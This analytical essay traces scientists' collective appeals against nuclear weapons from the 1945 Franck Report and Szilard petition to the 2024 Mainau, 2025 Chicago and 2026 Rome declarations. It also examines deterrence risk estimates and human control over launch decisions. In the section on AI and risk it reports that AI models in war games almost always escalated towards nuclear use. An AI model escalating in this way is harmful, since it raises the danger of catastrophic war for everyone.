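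Franck and his colleagues based their argument on the arms race they expected. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself through secrecy, because the basic physics was common knowledge and the Soviet Union almost certainly had its own uranium. Having more bombs would not protect American cities either, because an enemy who struck first could still destroy them. The remaining option was international control, which would require trust. Other countries were unlikely to trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. They expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

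The Franck Report also advised the government to postpone even the demonstration if international control looked unlikely, so that other countries would join the race later and the American lead would grow. Scientists could argue from national advantage when advising one government in private, but Russell could not have done so in a manifesto that he wanted people from both blocs to sign.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then petitioned President Harry Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed, from division directors to junior chemists. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It asks for less than Franck's committee did, because it drops the demonstration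 and accepts that the United States might eventually have to use the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Lists in the same archive file sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when each left the project.

Neither text was public at the time. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in May 1946, with cuts the army required. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, wrote in a 1971 letter that he had lain awake before Hiroshima wondering whether to tell the American people what was coming, and that he would have been right to do so. *Out of the nuclear shadow* (Mian, 2015) quotes this letter and describes how scientists turned from officials to the public. In January 1947 a committee that included Einstein, Szilard and the chemist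 Linus Pauling wrote that nobody could control the bomb except through "the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world".

Scientists still advised the government in secret. In 1949 a government committee that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. The government built it anyway and kept the committee's report classified until 1974.

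### Stockholm, Göttingen and Pauling's petition

In March 1950 Joliot-Curie's pro-Soviet World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal. The four-sentence appeal demanded a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control to enforce it, declared that any government using them first would be committing a crime against humanity, and asked "all men and women of good will" to sign. The council claimed about 273 million signatures, including those of the entire adult population of the Soviet Union, which suggests that many people had little choice. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, called the appeal "a propaganda trick".

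The Stockholm Appeal was partisan because of its sponsor and the military balance of the time, although its four sentences do not openly favour either bloc. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a handful but a larger army, so a ban would have weakened the West far more. The appeal's demands have since become common in disarmament appeals, and the Rome signatories also want to eliminate nuclear weapons and make first use less likely.

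Mass petitions and collective appeals also use signatures differently. Joliot-Curie's council wanted as many signatures as possible and did not care much whose they were. Five years later, Russell chose his signatories one by one. The organisers of the Rome assembly have tried to do both by having laureates sign first and then inviting everyone else to sign.

The Göttingen Manifesto of 12 April 1957 protested against a single policy. Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the new West German army, and a week earlier Adenauer had described them as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen West German nuclear scientists signed the manifesto in response, including Max Born and Otto Hahn, who had written the first Mainau Declaration, and two other laureates, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. Some of them had raised their worries privately with ministers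 several months before. The scientists pointed out that one tactical weapon could destroy a small city, and that a hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable for a time.

In the German original of the manifesto, the eighteen argued only that a small country such as theirs would do best to give up all nuclear weapons voluntarily. They accepted that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, though they thought this fear unreliable in the long run, and they said they were not competent to advise the great powers. A common English translation has them arguing for a ban on all nuclear weapons, which makes the manifesto look like an early call for abolition.

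They ended with a pledge that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. The pledge was partly symbolic, because Adenauer's plan relied on American warheads. Still, the signatories committed themselves to something, which the laureates did not do in their declarations of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Few of those laureates could have made a comparable promise about frontier AI. The AI company staff who attended the Rome assembly could have. But even the 1,300 developers and executives who issued their own statement two weeks later asked the US government to support tools for pacing the work, according to Clarke.

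Pauling's petition also made a single demand, an end to nuclear tests, but it gathered signatures worldwide. In May 1957 he wrote to thousands of American scientists asking for their support, and more than two thousand agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. Others then circulated the text abroad. On 13 January 1958 Pauling submitted it to the United Nations on behalf of himself "and 9234 Other Scientists", in the wording of the bound copy in Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013*. The signatories included 37 Nobel laureates. Time put the eventual total at 11,021 scientists from 49 countries.

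*An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* (Pauling, Condon and colleagues, 1957) gave two main reasons for stopping nuclear tests at once. The first was that fallout from every test harmed people's health and would lead to more children being born with serious defects. The second was that an agreement was feasible while "only three powers" had the bomb, whereas further testing would help more governments get it and make it more likely that one reckless leader would cause a war. The two reasons support different treaties, because moving tests underground, as the 1963 test-ban treaty allowed, deals with most of the fallout but still lets governments develop bombs. The worry about new nuclear powers soon proved justified, since France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

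President Eisenhower complained about "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". On fallout, this was unfair to at least one signatory, Hermann Muller, who had won his Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. The complaint applied better to the second reason, because predicting which governments would acquire the bomb, and what their leaders would do with it, is not a matter of physics or genetics. Pauling's thousands of signatures could show that concern about fallout was widespread among scientists, but they added much less to a political forecast.

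### Mainau 2024

On 5 July 2024, the last day of that year's Lindau meeting, 30 laureates in physics and chemistry signed a new warning about nuclear war. By late September the number had risen to 104, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The 74 later signatories came from every prize field and included the playwright Wole Soyinka, although the declaration describes its signatories as "the undersigned scientists of different countries".

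The text is five short paragraphs long. The laureates write that the world has been lucky so far, that governments are abandoning arms control, and that there is a "significant probability" of nuclear weapons being used, by accident or on purpose. Such use, they write, would probably end civilisation as we know it. They call on all nations to commit to ensuring that nobody uses the weapons again. The text ends, as the 1955 declaration did, by warning that nations not prepared to do what it asks "will cease to exist", but in 1955 the laureates had told nations to renounce force altogether.

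Most nuclear-armed governments could accept the 2024 demand without changing anything. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought", and they regard their arsenals as a way of preventing one. The laureates ask for no treaty, arms reduction or change in launch procedures, and they do not mention AI. In 2015, 36 laureates at Lindau signed a separate declaration on climate change, so each Mainau text has addressed only one danger.

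In the 2024 warning, the laureates write that the number of nuclear-armed countries, the number of warheads and the destructive power of those warheads have all increased "ten-fold" since 1955. This figure, the only one in the warning, is wrong on its most natural reading.

- **Countries.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons in July 1955. Nine countries had them in 2024, which is a threefold increase.
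- **Warheads.** The American stockpile in 1955 was about 2,400 warheads, by the government's own declassified count. Independent estimates give the Soviet Union about 200 and Britain about ten. The world total in early 2024 was about 12,100, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, or between four and five times as many.
- **Destructive power.** The American weapons of 1955 had a combined yield of about 2,900 megatons, according to figures the Department of Energy released in the 1990s. By 1994 the figure was down to about 2,400, and the United States has since retired roughly two-thirds of the warheads it had then. The yield of all nine arsenals together is probably of the same order today as in 1955.

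The signatories may have been thinking of the Cold War peak. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, some 27 times as many as in 1955, so "ten-fold" would then be too low for warheads and still too high for countries. The mistake does not undermine the warning, which depends on how likely governments are to use the weapons and on what would follow, but it gives the impression that arsenals have only grown. At Lindau in 2026, David Gross, who helped initiate the declaration, described the large reductions since the Cold War. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings also reported him as saying that each of the 70,000 weapons was about 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That would total roughly 100,000 megatons, several times what the arsenals ever contained.

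### The Chicago list

Gross and the astronomer Brian Schmidt, who initiated the 2024 declaration, followed it with a meeting to produce practical recommendations. It ran from 14 to 16 July 2025 at the University of Chicago and ended on the eightieth anniversary of the first nuclear test. Most sessions were closed. Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, whose foundation helped organise the Rome assembly a year later, spoke at the public one.

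Accounts of the meeting disagree about its size. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) give about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, while the University of Chicago reports that 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the declaration. The larger figures are probably for participants and the smaller ones for those who signed on the day. Other laureates signed later. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Experts Join Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) gives 100 laureates by the end of July, and *Physics Today* gave 129 in September, along with 44 experts. The Lindau organisers still gave 129 the following summer.

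They also disagree about the number of recommendations. Pugwash counts nine, the university and the James Martin Center count thirteen, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War counts fourteen on its website. All three counts can be right. The list has nine paragraphs containing fourteen requests, each introduced by "call on". Thirteen are addressed to states, and the last is addressed to scientists, academics, civil society and religious communities.

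| Chicago paragraph | Requests | What the signatories ask for | Nearest equivalent in the Rome Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | 1 | All states keep the moratorium and bring the test-ban treaty into force | None |
| Arms control | 3 | Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START; China discusses its arsenal; all states talk about reducing risks | Resumed talks, with no country or arms-control treaty named |
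| AI and other new technologies | 3 | All states discuss them; nuclear-armed states keep meaningful human control, allow more time for decisions and adopt a two-person rule | A treaty against "reckless integration"; longer decision times |
| Missile defence | 1 | China, Russia and the United States forgo massive investments | None |
| Space | 1 | All nations reaffirm and update the Outer Space Treaty | None |
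| Crisis communications | 1 | Nuclear-armed states add secure lines and hold more regular talks | Stronger crisis communications |
| Non-proliferation | 2 | All states recommit to the NPT, condemn proliferation even by allies and support multilateral diplomacy | Stronger norms of the NPT and the TPNW |
| Effects of nuclear war | 1 | All states fund research and support a UN scientific panel | A digital commons of data on global threats |
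| Public pressure | 1 | Scientists, civil society and religious communities press leaders to act | Education and involvement of young people |

Some of these requests are harder to meet than they look. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. In July 2025 it still lacked nine of these ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. According to Mian in 2015, China's position was that it would ratify once the United States had. Much therefore depends on the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999.

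The request about missile defence rests on an argument about deterrence. If one country builds a missile shield, its rivals may fear that it could attack first and then stop their weakened retaliation, and they can respond by building more missiles. The signatories therefore wanted the three largest nuclear powers to treat offensive and defensive weapons together. This directly challenged American policy, because two months earlier President Trump had announced a plan for a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $175 billion.

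In the paragraph on AI, the signatories first ask for international discussion of the scientific, legal and military implications of new technologies. They then acknowledge "the fallibility of AI" and ask nuclear-armed states for human control over command systems and more time to judge whether a warning is reliable. Finally, they acknowledge "the fallibility of human beings" and ask that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force. A two-person requirement would be a large change in the United States, with or without AI, because the president alone can order a launch there. The signatories treat AI throughout as one more thing that could go wrong in a nuclear crisis, and they ask nothing of the companies that develop it.

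The University of Chicago's account also mentions a call to monitor nuclear tests using satellites and AI. The published declaration does not include this call. It may have come from the discussions or an earlier draft.

### From Chicago to Rome

A year later the Rome signatories left out the test ban, New START, missile defence, the two-person rule, the Outer Space Treaty and the panel on the effects of nuclear war. The Chicago laureates had probably not lost interest in these. W. E. Moerner was still presenting the Chicago recommendations, including ratification of the test-ban treaty, at Lindau two weeks before the Rome ceremony.

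The test ban is the strangest omission, because the danger of renewed testing had grown since the Chicago list. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons again, though his energy secretary soon said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The most likely reason for the omissions is that more than 200 people from many fields had three days to agree on a short text about two technologies, and the Chicago list was already in print for anyone who wanted the details. But the two-person rule would have taken only one sentence and would have fitted well into the principle on AI and nuclear launch.

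The Rome signatories went further than Chicago on abolition. The Chicago signatories also considered it the only way to remove the risk of nuclear war completely, but they treated it as a longer-term aim that their measures would support. They did not ask for negotiations on it or mention the TPNW. In the Rome text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asks for negotiations within a time-bound framework and names the TPNW beside the NPT. This probably reflects the influence of the Vatican and of IPPNW, which helped initiate the meeting and had founded the campaign behind the TPNW. Chicago had also included supporters of abolition, such as Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, who called the Chicago measures "urgent and realistic" in Physics Today but insisted that only total elimination would prevent a catastrophe.

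The other large addition is the set of demands on AI developers, including published principles, liability and a coordinated slowdown. None of these has a counterpart in the Chicago list, and most would make sense even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

### Specific and general demands

It is easy to check whether governments have met a specific demand. After Pauling's petition, anyone could see whether a government was still testing nuclear weapons, just as anyone can now see that New START has no successor. The 2024 Mainau appeal was more general, so unless there were a nuclear war, its signatories would have trouble identifying a government that had ignored them. Specific demands are also more useful to sympathetic officials, who can prepare a treaty vote or rewrite a launch procedure but can do little with a general request to prevent disaster.

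Appeals that make specific requests go out of date sooner than those that state general principles. The Chicago signatories asked Russia and the United States to respect New START's limits while negotiating its successor, but the treaty expired seven months later. Szilard's petition lost its purpose within three weeks, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto's sentence about remembering our humanity dates from 1955 and is still in use. The Chicago signatories quoted it, and the Rome assembly did so a year later.

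More laureates signed the detailed Chicago list than the much vaguer Mainau text, 129 compared with 104, even though every item on a list is another possible reason to refuse. The experts seem to have been more hesitant. About 60 attended in Chicago, but only 44 had signed by September. People who work on missile defence or arms control may weigh each clause, while a laureate in medicine may sign to support the overall warning. Some experts may also have had employers who did not allow them to sign.

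A detailed text makes it clearer who would have to give up what. The Chicago signatories asked China, Russia and the United States alike to forgo large missile defences, but the United States was planning to spend the most on them. The Rome signatories avoided arguments over who would give up more by naming no country, but this lets each nuclear-armed government assume they mainly meant the others.

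Their vagueness is easier to excuse in the case of AI. The Chicago list could build on decades of diplomacy, from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to New START in 2010, by asking governments to ratify, replace or update existing agreements. No arms-control treaty covers frontier AI, so the Rome signatories could only outline what they wanted. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, thinks the declaration's practical value depends on governments and international organisations turning its principles into rules. The Chicago list had already done much of that work for nuclear weapons.

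## Whether fear of nuclear war can keep the peace

The Chicago signatories credited nuclear deterrence with some good and wanted to make it safer, but the Rome signatories, a year later, gave it no credit. Whether the Rome signatories were right depends on how likely a nuclear war is in any given year and how likely a large conventional war would be if no state had nuclear weapons. Nobody knows either probability precisely.

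### From "we do not deny" to "we reject"

In the first Mainau Declaration, Otto Hahn, Max Born and their fellow laureates conceded that fear of nuclear weapons was "perhaps" keeping the peace. But they called it "a delusion" for governments to think fear could prevent war for long, because fear and tension had often caused wars. They had little other evidence in 1955, less than three years after the first hydrogen bomb test.

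The laureates who signed at Mainau in 2024 did not mention deterrence and wrote only that the world had been "very lucky" so far. People who disagreed about why there had been no nuclear war could therefore sign the same text. The game theorist Robert Aumann signed it, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, he had said that bombers carrying nuclear weapons around the clock kept the Cold War from turning hot, and that disarming would have led to war.

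In Chicago, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War returned to the wording of 1955. Its members did not deny that fear "has played a role in preserving some stability among nations". This is firmer than the 1955 text, which said "perhaps", but it credits fear with "some stability" rather than "peace". They called a security structure "forever dependent on fear" a "reckless gamble" and added a reason that Hahn and Born had not given: "time and the law of probability are not on our side". The Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration*, which explains the recommendations, mentions "having more nuclear weapons than necessary to ensure deterrence", which suggests that some number is necessary.

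In Rome, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly rejected "the belief that lasting security can be built on fear" and asked the world to stop treating nuclear weapons as "permanent instruments of security". It did not address whether fear had prevented a war so far.

The Vatican's influence probably explains part of the change. John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, but in 2017 Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons. David Gross, who signed the declaration in Rome, is less categorical than its text. In *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, Ghose asked him in 2026 whether the world would ever get rid of nuclear weapons. "We're not recommending that", he replied, speaking of the Chicago group. He called the idea idealistic but said he hoped for it.

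### How a small yearly risk adds up

A short calculation illustrates the Chicago signatories' remark about probability. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is *p* every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) years. For Gross's figure of 2% a year, that is ln(0.5)/ln(0.98), or about 34 years.

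| Annual risk | Years until the chance of no nuclear war falls to one half | Chance of no nuclear war from 1955 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 93% |
| 1% | 69 | 49% |
| 2% | 34 | 24% |
| 5% | 14 | 3% |

In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), Gross calls his figure of about 35 years a "mean lifetime", but it is a half-life. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the average wait is longer, at 50 years, because in some futures the war comes only after a century or more.

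The calculation also assumes a constant risk. The Chicago signatories wrote that without sustained efforts by leaders there can be "no doubt that our luck will finally run out". That is true if the annual risk stays above some fixed level, however low, but not necessarily if it keeps shrinking. If the risk is 2% this year and falls by a twentieth every year, the chance that a nuclear war never happens is about two-thirds. Gross would accept a less ambitious reduction. He told Scientific American that a risk of 0.1% a year would give humanity a few hundred years to solve more of its problems.

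Uncertainty about the annual rate also changes the estimated chance of avoiding nuclear war. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 3.9% are equally likely has an average estimate of 2%, the same as Gross's, but should put the chance of 34 years without nuclear war at 61%, because the lower rate would make such a period almost certain.

At Gross's figure of 2% a year, the world had about one chance in four of avoiding nuclear war between the first Mainau Declaration and the Rome assembly (last column of the table). That chance is too high for the absence of nuclear war to rule out the figure. The absence of war does favour lower rates, because it was twice as likely at 1% and nearly four times as likely at 0.1%. Average rates above about 4% are hard to believe, since they would have left less than one chance in twenty of avoiding nuclear war for this long.

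A count of peaceful years doesn't show how close some of them came to war. John F. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, and if such a war would have gone nuclear, the risk from those two weeks alone, spread over the whole period, averages 0.5% to 0.7% a year. The count also suffers from a selection effect, because nobody would be left to count the years after a war that killed everyone. But most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so this weakens the evidence only slightly.

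### Where the two percent comes from

Gross started from a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, an estimate he attributes to "serious experts" in the twentieth century. He doubled it to 2% because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want the bomb, and Russia is fighting a major war in Europe. He told Ghose that the result was crude and not rigorous, and that he would like a solid estimate.

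Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, polled 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. They also converted the results of older surveys into yearly rates, which allows a comparison. The last two rows of the table show their own results, converted the same way.

| Survey and respondents | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
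|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| 2022, 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
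| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The 2015 row is doubtful, because Williams and colleagues elsewhere give that survey's median as 5% over 25 years, or 0.2% a year.

Only the security experts of 2005 reached Gross's rate of 2%, and their forecast included the use of even a single bomb. For a war that killed at least ten million people, the median estimates were 4 to 40 times lower. Gross's rate implies a 35% chance of nuclear war by 2045, whereas three-quarters of the experts polled in 2024 put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 18.5% or less.

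Two percent is therefore a defensible guess for the use of some nuclear weapon somewhere, but Gross applies it to the end of civilisation. He told Scientific American it was "a pretty safe assumption" that a nuclear war would kill anyone born today. Later in the interview he worried about a "small nuclear war" that would kill a few hundred million people. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but more than nine in ten people would survive. If one nuclear war in ten ended civilisation, his 2% would give civilisation a half-life of about 350 years.

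The surveys don't settle the matter either. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that two respected forecasting groups that autumn put the chance of a Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within twelve months at 16% and 5%. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. None of these events happened, but that barely helps decide who was right. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, forecasters normally calibrate themselves on many past cases, and they have almost none for nuclear war.

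### Deterrence among three powers, or nine

Gross also argues that deterrence worked, imperfectly, only because the Cold War had two main players. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he said at Lindau in 2026 that he could see no way for mutually assured destruction to have "any fixed point but disaster if you have three", let alone nine.

A fixed point here is what game theorists call an equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Gross's claim is false in the simplest model of deterrence, in which every state could still destroy any attacker after absorbing a first strike. Attacking would be suicidal, so as long as the others hold back, each state does best to hold back too. This holds for eighteen states as well as for two. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might even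 make war less likely.

Real governments depart from this model in ways that a third power makes worse. Some want arsenals as large as those of all their rivals combined, but no two of three states can both have that unless the third has no warheads. Retaliation doesn't require equal numbers, but American planners consider China and Russia together. An Atlantic Council analysis warned that if the United States kept its approach to planning, it would probably add one to two thousand warheads from its reserves to existing missiles and bombers. China and Russia would then feel pressure to respond.

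More nuclear states also means more pairs of states that could come into conflict. Two states make one pair, nine make 36 and eighteen make 153. Most of those pairs have nothing to fight about, but the experts whom Williams and colleagues polled divided the danger fairly evenly among five rivalries, including Russia and NATO, and India and Pakistan. Even if deterrence is fairly reliable within each rivalry, the chance that it fails in at least one grows with the number of rivalries.

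Specialists mostly agree with Gross that the nuclear balance is becoming less stable. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* describes a world of three great nuclear powers as "much less stable", with stronger incentives to use the weapons in a crisis. Litwak reaches a similar conclusion in *Tripolar Instability*, and the Russian researcher Luchina sees an accelerating arms race that may be extremely difficult to stop. But a less stable balance can still hold. Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), published before New START expired, found some action and reaction among the three governments but described the absence of arms racing as more notable. The research firm NSI (2021) wrote that theory about deterring two or more comparable rivals was "still emerging".

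Gross therefore treats a question that specialists consider open as if game theory had settled it. The world has also had at least three nuclear-armed states since Britain's first test in 1952, and at least five since China's in 1964. Most of their arsenals were small, so those decades are weak evidence about a world with three large ones, but they show that a third nuclear power doesn't quickly lead to disaster.

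### The case for deterrence, and the reply

The great powers fought each other repeatedly in the century before 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war. Defenders of deterrence think nuclear weapons are the reason. Williams and colleagues report that the participants in the 2024 survey who gave low estimates reasoned similarly. They thought that most leaders are rational, that the prospect of mutual destruction discourages nuclear use even during a war, and that safety mechanisms have improved.

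The best argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that abolition could bring back wars on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the world would have one more such war per century. That is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 820 million people. At Gross's rate of 2% a year, the average is 16 million deaths a year, and abolition is clearly better. At the rate implied by the nuclear experts of 2022, about 0.11%, the average is 900,000, and at the superforecasters' rate it is about 400,000. At these lower rates, the averages are too close to 800,000 to show which option is better. The comparison leaves out nuclear wars that would kill far more than a tenth of humanity, and the loss of future generations if civilisation never recovered, both of which favour abolition.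 It also leaves out the danger that states would rebuild their bombs in a crisis, which favours keeping them.

Abolitionists can reply that the long peace has other explanations. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they already had, would have prevented another world war even without nuclear weapons. Rational leaders can also still take risks. In the Cuban missile crisis, according to historians quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, American hawks favoured whatever was most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, "whether or not it ran a small risk of disaster".

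Nuclear threats can also protect an aggressor. According to a report cited by the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence in autumn 2022 saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Fear of escalation was later one reason Washington was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Defenders of nuclear deterrence can count the episode as a success, since NATO and Russia did not fight each other.

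Many experts now seem to doubt that fear of nuclear war will prevent a great-power war, but still expect it to limit one. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters for *Welcome to 2036*. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, but only 22% expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon. At least 18% of the respondents must therefore expect a world war without nuclear use, which Russell had thought impossible.

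Reforms that lower the risk of nuclear war offer a middle course between trusting deterrence and abolishing the weapons. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that six reforms together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Participants most favoured a secure communications network for leaders and fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces. The Rome signatories also ask for fail-safe reviews and better crisis communications. Halving Gross's 2% annual risk would double the half-life to 69 years. But the median expert gave each of the survey's two favourites only a 15% chance of adoption.

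On this evidence, the Chicago signatories took the better position. They granted that fear has probably helped keep the peace, denied that it can be trusted forever, and asked for measures to lower the risk in the meantime. The Rome signatories ask for many similar measures, but they leave out the concession about fear and so avoid the hardest question about abolition, namely what would restrain the great powers afterwards.

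### How AI could change the risk

The Rome signatories list several ways in which AI could make war more likely but don't estimate how much any of them would raise the risk. Even small changes in the annual risk would matter. If AI raised it from Gross's 2% to 2.5%, the half-life would drop from 34 years to 27, and if AI lowered it to 1.5%, the half-life would rise to 46.

W. E. Moerner told the Lindau meeting that AI models playing war games against each other had almost always escalated towards nuclear use. This is a good reason not to let such models make launch decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the risk of nuclear war will increase while people still make those decisions.

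AI might also undermine the ability to retaliate. Missile submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike, and analysts worry that AI could help an enemy find them by sifting data from many sensors. Participants in the 2024 survey were less concerned. Williams and colleagues list submarines becoming easier to detect among the events that did not change the median forecast. Perhaps participants thought an enemy would still struggle to destroy all the submarines at once.

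Other effects could lower the risk. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) considers how faster computers could change the chance of accidental war and make simulations of nuclear winter more accurate. A leader who believed a forecast that attacking would starve his own country would have another reason to hold back, even if the enemy could not retaliate. The median expert estimates that fail-safe reviews, which the Rome signatories want partly as a defence against AI, would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) recommends bringing AI safety researchers into talks between governments, because it is becoming easier to put AI into nuclear command systems.

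Whichever effect is larger, AI makes the past a less reliable guide to the future. The years since 1955 are the main evidence that deterrence works, and for most of that time people with slower machines assessed the warnings and managed the crises. Pugwash, reporting on the Rome assembly, wrote that AI raises "acute questions" for deterrence but that the nuclear order was already "fundamentally flawed". If AI changes how crises unfold, the long peace is weaker evidence that deterrence works, and Gross has less reason to project any fixed rate into the future.

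Gross told Ghose that he hopes nuclear weapons will be abolished because otherwise "there's always some risk an AI 100 years from now" could launch them. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 2%, as he estimates, the chance of avoiding one for 100 years is only 13%, so the present danger should worry him much more. That chance would rise to 90% if the annual risk fell to 0.1%, the level he would accept, and the distant danger from AI would then be a serious reason to eliminate the weapons.

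## Human control over the decision to launch

No nuclear-armed government says it wants a machine to decide on a launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will keep that decision. The Rome signatories want a treaty that preserves "meaningful human control", a term that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. The signatories don't define the term. Its possible definitions vary widely, and a leader who approves whatever a computer recommends would satisfy one of them.

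### What people would have to control

In the least strict sense, human control means that a person gives the order to launch. A government could meet this definition by having an officer turn a key whenever a computer signals. A stricter definition requires that this person also have the time, information and authority to refuse. The strictest requires that people also control the data and assessments behind the order, so that they would notice if a machine had misread its sensors or an intruder had tampered with them.

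The Rome signatories ask for something under each meaning, but in different parts of their text.

| Passage in the Rome Declaration | What it would secure |
|---|---|
| An automated system should never make the final decision to launch | A human order |
| Longer decision times, lower alert levels, a move away from launch on warning | Time to refuse |
| Fail-safe reviews against unauthorised control or manipulation by AI | Control of the evidence, and of the weapons themselves |
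| No cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications | Control of the evidence |
| A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI, to maintain meaningful human control | Any of these, depending on the definition |

Of the declaration's demands, only the one for a human launch order uses the word "never". The treaty might add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what counts as reckless. In criminal law, a person acts recklessly by knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a government that had tested its software and judged the risk worth taking could deny that it was reckless. It could then let AI sort satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way, draft possible responses and recommend one, as long as a person signed the order.

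The treaty would also be limited to "command, control, and launch systems". An intelligence agency's language model that summarises an enemy's intentions probably falls outside these categories, even if the president reads the summary during a crisis. A treaty that listed forbidden functions, such as recommending a nuclear strike, would be clearer. But compliance would be very hard to verify, since states are reluctant to admit inspectors and could change their software soon after an inspection.

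### Petrov, Perimeter and a leader with six minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could not be sure, but he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered as missile exhaust.

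Petrov had no authority to launch anything. A Soviet leader would have had to give the order whatever Petrov reported, so the Soviet Union had human control in the narrowest sense all night, but that control did nothing to expose the error. It helped that a person stood between the sensors and the leadership, had a few minutes to think, and knew enough about the system to doubt it. Petrov's superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

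AI could have made Petrov's job harder even if it had no role in the launch decision. His best reason to doubt the warning was the oddly small number of missiles. A language model summarising the same data could have supplied a plausible explanation for that number, such as a small strike meant to kill the leadership before the main attack.

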